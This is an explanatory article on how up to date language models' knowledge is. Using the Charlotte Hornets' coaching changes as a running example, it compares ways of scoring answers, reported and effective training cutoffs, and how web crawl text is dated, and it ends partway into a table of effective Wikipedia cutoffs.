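# Knowledge freshness in language models: defining it and measuring it across time slices of a pre-training corpus

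## Background: changing facts, web snapshots and cutoff dates

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, much of it gathered from the web over many years, and the model learns facts about the world from that text. Those facts can change after training ends. Knowledge freshness is, loosely, how up to date a model's knowledge is, though the term can be defined precisely in several ways.

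Knowledge freshness covers only what a model can answer from its own training. Many AI assistants search the web before they reply, so they can report last night's score without any change to the underlying model. Researchers call answers given without such help "closed-book". Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) noted in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* that, in this setting, the training text must contain any fact the model is to recall.

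### A fact with several true answers

Dhingra and colleagues contrast the capital of Alaska, which will probably be the same in twenty years, with the state's governor, whom almost nobody could predict that far ahead. Who governs Alaska is a time-sensitive fact, meaning one whose correct answer changes over time. Each answer has a validity interval, which runs from the date it becomes true to the date it stops being true.

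Another such fact is the head coach of the Charlotte Hornets, a professional basketball team in North Carolina. *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training* (Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues, 2026) uses it to illustrate its own set of questions. It is a good example because the team has changed coaches several times in a few years and news reports give the date of each change.

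The Charlotte Hornets appointed James Borrego as head coach on 10 May 2018 (WCCB Charlotte, *Charlotte Hornets Firing Head Coach James Borrego*) and fired him on 22 April 2022 (Sports Illustrated, *Hornets Fire Coach James Borrego*, 2022). They then agreed terms with Kenny Atkinson, an assistant coach at Golden State, but NECN reported that he had backed out. Steve Clifford got the job instead on 24 June 2022 (Sports Illustrated, *Steve Clifford Agrees to Return As Hornets Coach*, 2022). He had already coached the team from 2013 to 2018. In early April 2024, Clifford announced that he would leave after the season (Williams, 2024, *Hornets coach Steve Clifford to leave at season's end*). Axios' *Charlotte Hornets hire Charles Lee as head coach* (2024) dates Lee's appointment to 9 May. Lee was still head coach when the team beat Washington on 30 November 2026 (Beckett, 2026, *Hornets Beat Wizards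 115-103, End Seven-Game Losing Streak*).

| Head coach | Answer becomes true | Answer stops being true |
|---|---|---|
| Steve Clifford (first spell) | 2013 | 2018 |
| James Borrego | 10 May 2018 | 22 April 2022 |
| Steve Clifford (second spell) | 24 June 2022 | End of the 2023–24 season |
| Charles Lee | 9 May 2024 | Still true on 30 November 2026 |

Even this well-documented case has ambiguities. "Steve Clifford" is a correct answer for two separate periods, so a model that gives his name may be drawing on text from 2017 or from 2023. The year 2024 has two correct answers, since Clifford coached the team for the first months of the year and Lee took over in May. Lee's starting date is also slightly imprecise. ABC News' *Charlotte Hornets hire Celtics assistant coach Charles Lee* reported that he would stay with the Boston Celtics through their playoff run before joining the Hornets full-time.

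Fabre and colleagues give an example of a dated question, one that names the year it asks about: "Who coached the Hornets in 2024?" They mark "Charles Lee" as correct and give "Steve Clifford" zero. But their written rule accepts any answer valid in the year in question, so Clifford's score under that rule depends on whether the underlying record lists him for 2024. An undated question ("Who is the head coach of the Hornets?") avoids the problem of two coaches sharing a year, but the model then has to infer which moment the questioner means.

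### How facts get into a model, and why they stay as they are

Pre-training is the first stage of building a language model and supplies most of its factual knowledge. Suppose the training text contains a sentence reporting that Charlotte has named Charles Lee as head coach. The model receives the opening words and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The training software then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually follows slightly more probable next time. Fabre and colleagues trained models of six billion weights this way for 600,000 steps of about 4.2 million tokens each, or some 2.5 trillion tokens in all.

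A language model stores the fact that Lee coaches the Hornets only as a tendency to give "Lee" a high probability after certain words. Each training sentence that names Borrego or Clifford as the coach shifts probability toward that name instead. Training also generally ignores the date of each document. Dhingra and colleagues called the likely result averaging. For example, a model trained on text that places LeBron James on the Cavaliers and text that places him on the Lakers may have low confidence in either answer.

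They found some evidence for this in models of about 770 million weights, small by present standards, which learned to fill in blanks rather than predict the next word. One model trained on news from 2010 to 2018 without date labels, while others each specialised in a single year. The mixed model did better on answers that had stayed true for a long time, and the single-year models did better on answers valid for less than five years. Borrego's four years and Clifford's second spell of two would both fall in the latter group.

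Developers save a model's weights when training ends, and answering questions does not change them. If a user tells the model that the Hornets have a new coach, it may use that information for the rest of the conversation, but the next user's conversation starts from the same weights. Changing the stored answer takes further training. Developers also save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, so researchers can test the same model with the same question at several stages.

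A model that has only been pre-trained is called a base model. It continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given a question about the Hornets, it may well produce three more quiz questions. Researchers therefore put solved examples before the question they want answered. Fabre and colleagues' illustration starts with a question about the White House communications director in 2024 and its answer, Ben LaBolt, so that a name is the natural continuation when the Hornets question follows. Most people use models that developers have trained further on examples of instructions and good replies. This instruction tuning makes a model easier to question, but it can also make the model decline to answer or change which of several stored answers it gives. Much of the research on freshness uses base models for that reason.

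### Snapshots of the web

Much of the text for pre-training comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has collected web pages since 2008 and distributes them for free. It publishes a new crawl, or snapshot, about once a month. Each snapshot is collected at a known date and typically contains more than two billion pages. The snapshot described in Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) contains 2.14 billion pages gathered between 7 and 20 August 2026. About 0.7 billion were at addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. The other two-thirds were at addresses that earlier crawls had visited, so much of the text in a new snapshot can be old.

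Raw snapshots are full of menus, spam and repetition, so developers filter them before use. Fabre and colleagues extracted the plain text and dropped documents shorter than 500 characters or longer than a million. They kept documents in 24 European languages and used classifiers to score each one for quality, weighting resemblance to books or Wikipedia more heavily than resemblance to scientific writing. They then removed most of the low-scoring documents.

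The team also removed duplicates, discarding any paragraph in which less than a fifth of the content was new. When a news agency's report of Lee's appointment appears word for word on a hundred sites, a filter of this kind will remove most of the copies, so the new name will appear less often in the training data than on the web.

The usual last step is to pool many snapshots and shuffle them. Fabre and colleagues built their comparison model this way, using snapshots from 2020 to 2024. After shuffling, a 2020 page that names Borrego can easily come after a 2024 page that names Lee, and nothing in the order of the text marks one as newer. A practical advantage of shuffling is that the blend of material stays much the same throughout training. The same researchers set out to test the alternative, chronological training, in which the text is arranged by date.

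### Cutoff dates

Developers often publish a reported cutoff, the date when a model's training data ends. Among the models that Fabre and colleagues tested, Meta's Llama 3.1 has a reported cutoff of December 2023 and Google's Gemma 3 has one of August 2024. When the researchers had no official date, they used the release date, which is only an upper limit. A model released in October 2025 cannot have been trained on later text, but its data may end many months earlier.

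These dates change what counts as a failure. Llama 3.1 could not have learned about Lee, and "Steve Clifford" is the best answer its training could support. Gemma 3 may have had about three months of reports on Lee's appointment, but it may not have learned from them. A reported cutoff limits what a model could know but gives little indication of how much it learned from the period just before that date. Fabre and colleagues note from earlier work that models are often more accurate about years well before their cutoff than about the final ones. Researchers therefore also estimate an effective cutoff by testing the model.

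### Perplexity, cloze scoring and F1

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. It is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that occurred. If a text has two tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had been choosing at random among four equally likely tokens each time. Perplexity requires no questions, which makes it convenient to compute on, say, each month's news. But it depends on every word of the text, so a rise may come from new slang or a new subject as easily as from a changed fact, such as a team's new coach.

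Cloze scoring tests a model on a particular fact. The researcher supplies a question and several candidate answers, and the model's choice is the candidate to which it assigns the highest probability. Long names tend to have lower probabilities than short ones because they contain more text, so Fabre and colleagues divide the logarithm of each probability by the number of characters. If "Charles Lee" has a probability of 0.315 and "Steve Clifford" has one of 0.20, their scores are about −0.105 and −0.115 per character, and the model's choice is Lee, who has the higher score. With four candidates, random guessing is right a quarter of the time.

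The F1 score applies to answers that the model writes itself. It combines the share of words in the answer that are correct with the share of the correct words that the answer contains. If the correct answer is "Charles Lee", then "Coach Charles Lee" has two correct words out of three and includes both words of the name, for an F1 of 0.8. Because F1 only compares words, "Spike Lee" would score 0.5 even though he is a different person. Where several answers are valid, both Dhingra's team and Fabre's use the best match.

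### One model, four kinds of answer

A single model can look fresh or stale depending on how a researcher obtains its answer. In an invented example, a model is asked the undated Hornets question in December 2026. It assigns a probability of 0.40 to "Steve" as the first word of its reply and 0.35 to "Charles", with smaller amounts for "James" and "Kenny". After "Charles", it assigns 0.9 to "Lee". After "Steve", it assigns only 0.5 to "Clifford", because basketball has other coaches named Steve.

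Cloze scoring selects Charles Lee, the current answer, because his full name has a probability of 0.35 × 0.9 = 0.315, compared with 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.20 for Steve Clifford, an older true answer. If the model instead generates a reply by taking the most likely word at each step, it starts with "Steve" and produces Steve Clifford. Many systems pick words at random in proportion to their probabilities, in which case the same model will occasionally produce Kenny Atkinson. His name is wrong for every year, although it briefly looked like the next correct answer in June 2022. If the model has been instruction-tuned, some of the probability may also go to a refusal, such as a reply that it has no current information about the team.

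Fabre and colleagues' illustration contains such a split, with Lee ranked first among the candidates and "Steve Clifford" as the written reply. It is a diagram of the method, not a measured result, but it shows how much a verdict can depend on the scoring. When Lee is the only accepted answer, F1 gives zero to Clifford, Atkinson and the refusal alike, though only Clifford is out-of-date knowledge. Cloze scoring cannot register a refusal, because the model has to rank one of the candidates first.

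### Reading a low score on recent questions

When Fabre and colleagues tested a range of openly available models, scores fell as the questions became more recent, and for 2024 they were often close to random guessing. Such a decline is sometimes, but not always, due to staleness. A stale model may have been trained on plenty of text about Lee and still rank Clifford first, because that text did not displace the older answer in its weights.

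A model can get the same low score because its training data contain little about a fact. Training data that end in December 2024 include less than eight months of reporting on Lee as head coach, compared with almost four years on Borrego. A model might do just as badly on a little-known fact from 2015 for the same reason, but that would not make its answer out of date.

Another possible cause is that the recent questions are harder. Borrego held the job for all of 2020, so a question about that year has one answer. Two men held it during 2024, so the model must tell them apart or match whichever one the answer key lists. A model that knows both years equally well could still score lower on 2024. The three causes can also act together, and a chart of scores by year does not show how much of a decline is due to each.

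## What it means for a model's knowledge to be up to date

Whether an answer is up to date depends on the date someone has in mind when judging it. Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Set the Clock*, expressed this as a set of valid answers that varies with time. For each question q they keep a list of entries (a, tˢ, tᵉ), where a is an answer and tˢ and tᵉ are the start and end of its validity interval. The valid answers at time t are then

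A(q, t) = { a : the list for q has an entry (a, tˢ, tᵉ) with tˢ ≤ t ≤ tᵉ }

and a reply is correct at time t if it belongs to that set.

Let q be "Who is the head coach of the Charlotte Hornets?" On 1 January 2020, the set of correct answers contains only James Borrego, and on 1 January 2025 it contains only Charles Lee. In May 2022, after Borrego's dismissal and before Steve Clifford's return, the set is empty and any name is wrong. Zhao and colleagues count time in years, which removes that gap but creates overlaps. Under their rule, the set for 2022 contains Borrego and Clifford, and the set for 2024 contains Clifford and Lee.

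The formula works for any date t, so a researcher has to choose one. It could be the day someone asks the question, the last day of the training data, or a date given in the question. The same reply can be correct for one of these dates and wrong for another.

### Freshness and age in copied databases

Database researchers worked on a simpler version of this problem. Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, studied how to keep a local copy of web pages current when the pages' owners change them without notice. Their group at Stanford held a copy of 42 million pages, and a program had to revisit a page to find out whether it had changed. They defined two measures for each item in the copy:

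- Freshness is 1 if the item matches its source now, and 0 otherwise.
- Age is 0 if the item matches its source now. Otherwise it is the time since the source changed.

Averaging over all items gives the freshness and age of the whole copy. If 15 of 20 items match, freshness is 0.75. Two copies in which every item is wrong both have a freshness of 0, but one may have an average age of a day and the other a year.

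Cho and Garcia-Molina assumed that changes happen at random at an average rate λ. The chance that an item still matches its source a time t after it was copied is e^(−λt), which is also its expected freshness. Its expected age is t − (1 − e^(−λt))/λ. Suppose basketball teams change their head coach once every four years on average, so λ is 0.25 per year. A list of coaches that was fully correct when it was copied two years ago has an expected freshness of e^(−0.5), or about 0.61, and an expected age of about five months. If teams changed coach every year on average, the figures would be about 0.14 and fourteen months.

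For a language model without web search, these figures are a ceiling on accuracy. A model that perfectly learned every team's coach from data ending two years ago would still get about four in ten wrong today. The same model would seem much more up to date on slow-changing facts than on fast-changing ones, so its score can vary widely between question sets. The assumption that changes happen at random times is only approximate here, since teams often replace coaches between seasons and many political offices have fixed terms.

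### From database items to model answers

Both measures also apply to a model's replies. A reply's freshness is 1 if it belongs to A(q, t) and 0 otherwise, and its age is the time since it was last valid. If a model is asked on 5 December 2026, the answer "Borrego" is about four years and seven months old, and "Clifford" is more than two and a half years old. Some scoring rules combine the two measures, giving an outdated answer less credit the older it is.

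The database notion of freshness fits language models poorly in several ways. A database item was correct when the program copied it, but training does not guarantee that a model's answer was correct when its data ended. A model whose data end in December 2024 may name Borrego on its first day of use, an answer already more than two and a half years out of date. It may also name Kenny Atkinson, and that answer has no age because he never held the job.

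A database also stores one value for each item, while a model spreads probability over many possible replies. In the invented example in the background section, cloze scoring would give a freshness of 1, and taking the most likely word at each step would give 0. Sampling many replies would give an average of about 0.315, the probability of Lee's name.

Questions with several valid answers also cause problems. If two people run a company jointly, a model that names only one of them is correct under A(q, t), even if it never learned about the other. Clifford's two spells make the age of his name ambiguous, because it stopped being valid in 2018 and again in 2024. Measuring from 2024 gives the lower age, which favors the model.

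When a model refuses to answer, there is nothing to compare with the source. Scoring the refusal as 0 treats it like a wrong answer, although a refusal misleads nobody. Leaving refusals out favours a model that answers only easy questions. It is fairer to report both the share of questions the model answered and the freshness of those answers.

### Correct, outdated and irrelevant answers

An answer that names a former coach scores 0, the same as one that names someone who never coached the team. *DyKnow* (Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi, 2024) therefore sorts answers into correct, outdated and irrelevant, using Wikidata, a public database that volunteers keep current and that often records when each value was valid. For a question about the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo's club, Al-Nassr counted as correct, Juventus and Real Madrid as outdated, and the Lakers, a basketball team, as irrelevant.

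One study tested 24 models on 130 facts about political leaders, athletes' teams and the heads of large organisations. The questions were in the present tense and named no year. Each fact had three differently worded questions, and a model was marked correct on that fact if it gave the current answer to any of them. A model that gave an outdated answer twice and the current one once would therefore pass. The scores show whether a model can give the current answer more than whether it usually does.

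GPT-4, the best performer, was correct on 80% of facts, outdated on 13% and irrelevant on 7%. The share of outdated answers can be misleading on its own. OpenELM 270M, a very small model, gave fewer outdated answers than Meta's Llama 3 (28% against 36%), but 61% of its answers were irrelevant, against 7% for Llama 3. Of the answers that were true at some time, about 30% of OpenELM's and about 61% of Llama 3's were current.

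The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 was correct on 76% of facts, and the base model on 57%. Meta built the tuned version from the base model, so part of the improvement may come from a change in which stored answer the model gives. The comparison does not isolate that effect, because instruction tuning can also add facts, and Mousavi and colleagues told the tuned model to reply with only the name.

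Every model was scored against the answers that Wikidata held on 18 December 2023. GPT-2, released in 2019, gave outdated answers on 42% of facts, though some of those answers may have been correct when its training ended. The fixed date can also penalise a newer model. If it correctly named a leader appointed in January 2024, its answer would have counted as irrelevant because that name was not among the December answers. A refusal would also count as irrelevant.

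### Five notions of up-to-date knowledge

The label "outdated" does not show whether the world changed after training or the model passed over a newer answer that it had learned. Separating these cases requires more than one notion of being up to date:

- Correct at the time of use: the model's reply to an undated question is valid on the day someone asks it.
- Correct as of the training cutoff: the reply to an undated question was valid on the last day of the training data.
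- Holding the newest fact: when the question names a date near the end of the training data, the model gives the answer that was valid then.
- Giving the newest fact by default: when the question names no date, the model gives the most recent answer it has learned.
- An accurate sense of the current year: whatever year the model takes it to be is the right one.

People who use a model for current information mostly care whether it is correct when they use it, and that can change while the model stays the same. In *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, Zhang and Choi (2023) distinguish the dates of the training data, the question, and any documents the system consults. They used questions with known answers for both 2018 and 2021, and 48% of the answers had changed. A model trained on the 2018 answers matched 36.0% of them exactly, but the same model matched only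 17.4% of the 2021 answers.

Correctness as of the cutoff removes that effect. A model that gives the newest fact it knows by default can still fail this standard if it never learned a more recent one. Suppose the training data end in December 2024 but the model never learned of Lee's appointment. If it answers "Steve Clifford", it gives the newest fact it has, but the answer is wrong as of the cutoff. Zhao and colleagues consider this behaviour desirable, and designed one of their training methods to make a model fall back on the most recent answer it knows.

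Their experiments are also good evidence that a model can hold a newer fact and still give an older one by default. Meta's LLaMA 2 has a cutoff of September 2022, but its replies best matched the correct answers for 2019. The researchers trained it further on 5,000 questions paired with their 2022 answers, with no dates in the prompts. They chose questions for which LLaMA 2 could already produce something close to the right answer in ten attempts, because they wanted to redirect existing knowledge without teaching new facts.

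Extra training aimed at 2022 raised LLaMA 2's score on that year's answers by up to 62% relative to its original score. The test questions came from different Wikipedia pages than the training questions, so the extra training is unlikely to have supplied their answers. More plausibly, LLaMA 2 already held many of the newer facts and the training changed which facts it gave. Practice at answering questions in the right format probably accounts for some of the gain, but it does not easily explain why the same method, aimed at 2010, raised the score on that year's answers to as much as 2.8 times its original level.

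Zhao and colleagues measured a model's choice among older and newer answers, though they describe their method as adjusting its "internal sense of time". Identifying the current year is a different task. A model's weights stay fixed after training, so they don't update as the date changes. Asked in December 2026 how long Lee has coached the Hornets, a model that answers as if it were still December 2024 would reply "about seven months". It has the right coach and starting date, but its answer is two years too short.

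A model that knows the date can use it to judge which of its facts may have expired. Zhang and Choi propose lowering the model's confidence in a fact when more time has passed since training than facts of that kind usually last. For example, suppose a model trained to the end of 2021 names Borrego as coach at the end of 2022. If coaches last about four years, the one-year gap is too short for the rule to lower confidence. But Borrego started in May 2018, so a four-year term would have ended in the spring of 2022. Zhang and Choi acknowledge that an ideal rule would include the start date, but leave it out for simplicity. Using their predictions of how long facts last still reduced the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy by 50–60% in two question-answering systems.

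Developers can also supply recent facts in a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 9 November, mentions the release of another model, Claude Fable 5, in June 2026 and its temporary withdrawal that month. According to the prompt, these events fall after Claude's training data, and Claude knows of them only from the prompt itself. A researcher who questions Claude through the app is therefore testing the prompt as well as the weights.

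### Four imagined models

A model can be up to date under some of the five notions and out of date under others. For example, four models might have training data that ends in December 2024 and assume, unless told otherwise, that it is still that month. The first knows that Lee is the new coach but names Clifford by default. The second knows only Lee and never learned of an earlier coach. The third refuses every question about recent events. People use these three in December 2024. The fourth learned the latest facts in its training data and gives them by default, but people are still using it in December 2026.

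| | Knows Lee, names Clifford by default | Knows only Lee | Refuses recent questions | Learned the latest facts, in use two years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct at the time of use | No | Yes | No | For the Hornets, but not for facts that have since changed |
| Correct as of the cutoff | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Holds the newest fact when asked with its date | Yes | Yes | No answer to score | Yes |
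| Gives the newest fact by default | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Accurate sense of the current year | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The model that names Clifford by default would get full marks on a test of dated questions about 2024, but its users would keep getting the old name. Its developer can fix this by adding the date to the question, without collecting new text.

The model that has learned only Lee satisfies all five notions but is still a poor source of information. It answers "Lee" when asked who coached the Hornets in 2020, although A(q, 2020) contains only Borrego. All five notions concern the newest fact or the present date, so none tests knowledge of the past. The model's correct answer for 2024 also doesn't show that it connects coaches with years. Questions about several years would expose the problem.

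Because the third model refuses to answer, it scores no points in the table's first four rows, but it also never gives an outdated answer. It may well have learned about Lee during training. Cloze scoring could show whether it did, if the researcher has access to the model's probabilities.

Two years later, the model's answer about the Hornets is still correct only because Lee happens to have kept his job. If each team changes coaches once every four years on average, about four in ten of the model's answers about coaches would be wrong by December 2026. Better training on the same text would not correct those answers. Giving the model today's date would correct errors about the year but would not supply the new coaches' names.

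### Reported, effective and reliable cutoffs

The reported cutoff is one date that can be used to judge whether a model's knowledge is up to date. Another is the effective cutoff, which researchers find by testing the model. It is the date of the version of a source that best matches what the model has learned. The effective cutoff may be well before the reported one and may differ from one source to another.

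Anthropic also publishes a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date "through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable". The training data cutoff covers the broader range of text that the model saw. Anthropic's *Models overview* put the two cutoffs a month apart for Claude Sonnet 3.7. The gap was six months for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on public information up to July 2025. In a later edition of *Models overview*, two of three models had a gap of five months and the third had none. The two dates also coincide for Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, according to its Anthropic documentation page.

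Other developers often publish a single date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a "knowledge cutoff" of 30 April 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* lists March 2026.

| Model | Reliable knowledge cutoff | Training data cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | October 2024 | November 2024 |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | March 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | July 2025 |
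| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | August 2025 | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | January 2026 | January 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Single date: 30 April 2026 | |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Single date: March 2026 | |

Anthropic's current lineup, which includes the newer Claude Fable 5.2, has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026 throughout, Anthropic reports.

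Whether an answer counts as stale can depend on which cutoff date it is judged against. Suppose a team appointed a new coach in April 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 names the old one. That answer is correct as of the model's reliable cutoff, January 2025, but out of date as of its training data cutoff, July 2025, and the training data may well have covered the change.

A reliable cutoff is also partly a matter of judgement, since the definition sets no threshold for "extensive" or "reliable". When Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 came out in May 2025, Anthropic described their knowledge as most extensive and reliable up to March 2025. A later Anthropic table kept March as the end of the models' training data but put the reliable date at January, so the company seems to have revised its judgement even though the models had not changed.

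Developers do not always distinguish a model's reliable cutoff from the date its training data ends. Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* states that Claude Sonnet 4.6 "was trained on data up until August 2025", which appears to be its reliable cutoff. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the same page gives July 2025, which is the end of its training data. Google gave a knowledge cutoff of January 2025 for its Gemma 4 models in answer to a form that asked for the period of data collection. That answer does not include a starting date or specify whether any of the text is newer.

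Researchers who want to know what a model can be expected to answer well should use its reliable cutoff, while those who need material the model cannot have seen should use the latest plausible end of its training data. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) needed unseen material for *RE-SEARCH* because they wanted models to work out the ideas in research papers without having read them. They listed Claude Sonnet 4.5 under July 2025 and chose only papers that became public after 31 August 2025. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, they noted the developer's date of about May 2025 and an outside audit's effective cutoff of July 2025. The developer of Qwen3.6 had reported no cutoff, so they relied on the audit's estimate of December 2024.

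## What a time slice of web text contains

To measure an effective cutoff or train a model on text in date order, a researcher has to know how old the text is. For most web text, the only recorded date is the crawl date, when a crawler (a program that collects pages) fetched the page. A time slice labelled 2024 usually contains text fetched in 2024, much of which may be older.

A slice of web text defined by crawl date can contain text from any earlier year. *DatedGPT* (2026) gives the example of a page written in the 1990s and crawled in 2015. The project still used crawl dates to divide FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web text, into twelve yearly slices from 2013 to 2024. Crawl dates suited its goal of building models with no information from after a chosen year, because a page cannot contain anything newer than the day it was crawled.

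### How old text gets into a new crawl

Pages stay online for years, and crawlers return to them. According to *Privacy at Scale* (2020), 825 million of the 2.65 billion pages in Common Crawl's May 2019 snapshot, or 31%, were at addresses that no earlier crawl had included. The share in the August 2026 snapshot was similar, at one-third.

Common Crawl builds each month's list of pages from its records of earlier crawls and favours well-linked sites. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026), a study by three researchers at the Common Crawl Foundation, treats the crawls from 2020 to 2025 as repeated samples from a changing population of web domains. Two separate ways of fitting the study's model put about 40% of the population in a permanent core that every crawl visits. The estimate is for whole domains, though, and a domain in the core can publish new pages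 every day.

Individual pages turn over much faster. Thompson (2024) reported in *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl* that a crawl from 2019 and one from 2023 shared less than 0.4% of their pages. Old text can therefore come from pages the crawler has not fetched before. If a crawler first reaches a 2012 match report in 2024, it adds twelve-year-old text to the 2024 slice. Other sites also copy articles, so old text can appear at a new address.

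The same document can also appear in several slices. FineWeb's developers removed duplicates within each snapshot but not between snapshots, as *SciTBERT* (2026) points out. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) made the same choice for its 114 monthly slices, which run from May 2013 to July 2024, because comparing each month with earlier ones could delete pages on which only a few facts had changed. For example, when the Charlotte Hornets replaced Steve Clifford with Charles Lee as head coach, a page about the team may have changed by only a few words. A filter that kept only the first of several near-duplicates would discard the version that names Lee.

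*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) estimated the age of the text in C4, a widely used training corpus built from a single Common Crawl snapshot of April 2019. It dated a random sample of a million C4 web addresses by when the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that preserves old web pages, first indexed each one. By that measure, 92% of the text was from 2011 to 2019, and a small but noticeable amount was ten to twenty years old when Common Crawl collected it.

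These ages are rough estimates. The Internet Archive had indexed only about 65% of C4's URLs. It sometimes finds a page many months after its creation, which makes the text look newer than it is. Text can also look older than it is, because the owner of a page first indexed in 2011 may have rewritten it in 2018.

### Other ways to date a page

Many pages carry a publication date, but their contents can change afterwards. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested Google's date filter on 393 forecasting questions with known outcomes. For each question, they searched for pages from before the day the question opened. A language model checked the 38,879 retrieved pages and found that 33.2% contained information from after that day.

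Some of these pages had been kept up to date. A database of missile tests, first published in 2017, listed launches up to 2023. A 2016 article was unchanged, but a list of related stories beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023. A third page gave 2020 as the date of its last update but described Finland joining NATO in 2023. Later information was more common for older dates, appearing on about 46% of pages for questions from 2021 and 27% for questions from 2025. These pages came from searches on particular news topics, so the rate for ordinary web text could be quite different.

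A crawled copy is less exposed to this problem because it stops changing when the crawler saves it. If the publication date is right, any later additions were made between that date and the crawl. The two dates can therefore narrow down when a page's text was written, although an article may also reprint or quote something older.

Web servers can send another date with the page, in the Last-Modified header. Thompson found this header on only about 17% of successful responses. He compared it with the crawl time for pages fetched on two days in September 2023. The two times were identical in 53% of cases and within three seconds in 70%. This is probably because many servers assemble a page when someone requests it and record the time of the request as the modification time, so a ten-year-old article can appear to be a few seconds old. Other dates were off by a whole number of hours, probably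 because the server had given local time without naming the time zone.

The most precise record is a page's revision history. Wikipedia keeps every version of an article and the time an editor saved it, so a researcher can recover the exact text for any date. Few other websites offer this. A new revision may still correct one sentence and leave another outdated. Li and colleagues addressed this by comparing successive copies of Wikipedia and separating the facts that had changed from those that had not.

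| Dating method | What the date records | Main errors |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl date | When a crawler fetched the page | The text may be years older |
| Publication date | When the page first appeared, according to its owner | Later edits and sidebars add newer text, and some dates are wrong |
| Last-Modified header | When the server last changed or generated the page | Most pages lack it, and it often matches the crawl time |
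| First indexing by the Internet Archive | When the archive first found the address | Many addresses are missing, and later edits do not count |
| Revision history | When an editor saved each version | Few sites have one, and new versions can keep outdated sentences |

### Testing a model on old versions of a page

Researchers can use a page's revision history to test which version a model has learned best. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" for that version's date and looked for separate cutoffs for Wikipedia and a newspaper.

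The team at Johns Hopkins University built two sets of dated text. WikiSpan contains monthly versions of 5,000 of Wikipedia's most heavily edited articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. NewsSpan contains a different set of 500 New York Times articles for each month from January 2016 to July 2020, sorted by publication date. It stops there because Common Crawl removed the newspaper's articles from later snapshots over copyright concerns.

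The researchers measured a model's perplexity on the opening of each document, using the first 512 tokens for Wikipedia and 256 for news. Some versions gave wildly unusual results, for instance when an article had turned into a redirect for a month. They therefore discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of values in each month and averaged the rest. If pₘ is the average for month m, and p_min and p_max are the lowest and highest monthly averages, the relative perplexity is

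rₘ = (pₘ − p_min) / (p_max − p_min)

This puts every model on a scale from 0 to 1. Monthly averages of 10.0, 9.5 and 9.8 would become 1, 0 and 0.6, and the middle month would be the effective cutoff because it has the lowest value. However, rescaling hides the size of the differences. Averages of 10.00, 9.99 and 9.996 would produce the same three numbers, even though the model predicts all three versions almost equally well. Cheng and colleagues also caution that some minima are broad, so the effective cutoff is better treated as a range of likely dates.

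To find out why the minimum fell where it did, they searched several open training corpora, nearly 4 trillion tokens in all, for copies of the WikiSpan articles:

1. They used the first 512 words of an article as a query and took the ten best matches from a standard keyword search.
2. They compared each match with every monthly version of the article by edit distance, which counts the single-character changes that turn one text into another.
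3. They kept a match if its distance from the closest version was less than 20% of its own length.
4. They assigned it to the month of that version, dividing the credit equally if several months tied.

Because the search is limited to ten matches, it undercounts any article with dozens of copies. The query text came from the Wikipedia version that the model's developers deliberately included, which should favour matches close to that version's date. This makes the large amounts of older text the search found more convincing.

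### Models that match older versions of Wikipedia

The method gave the expected date for models trained on the Pile, an open collection of 22 datasets. The Pile includes a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, repeated three times. Three model families trained on it (Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J) had a clear drop in perplexity at about March 2020. The corpus search also found more matching text for that month than for any other.

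The result for news articles was similar. Perplexity began to rise in early 2020, when the Pile's last Common Crawl snapshot ends. Newspapers seldom rewrite old articles, so there are few competing versions of a story, and the rise mostly marks the point where the training data stopped including new articles.

The training data for RedPajama, a later model, included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model's perplexity was lowest for versions from about mid-2019. The corpus search may explain why. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in the training data were versions from before 2023, and most had come in through Common Crawl. The largest concentration was around mid-2019.

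FalconRW's developers excluded everything from wikipedia.org from its training data. But the model still predicted Wikipedia articles best as they stood around January 2020, about three years before that data ended. Cheng and colleagues found copies of the articles from other websites in the corpus.

These dates do not seem to depend much on model size or the number of articles tested. Pythia models with 460 million to 12 billion parameters had their minimum at the same point, although the smaller models' curves were more uneven. The estimates for RedPajama, OLMo and LLaMA stayed much the same with as few as 100 articles but became less consistent with 50.

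The method has since produced larger gaps for newer models. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) collected eight of the original estimates and applied the same test to five more models. The effective cutoff for Wikipedia was, on average, 2.71 years away from the end of the training data.

| Model | End of training data | Effective cutoff for Wikipedia | Gap |
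|---|---|---|---|
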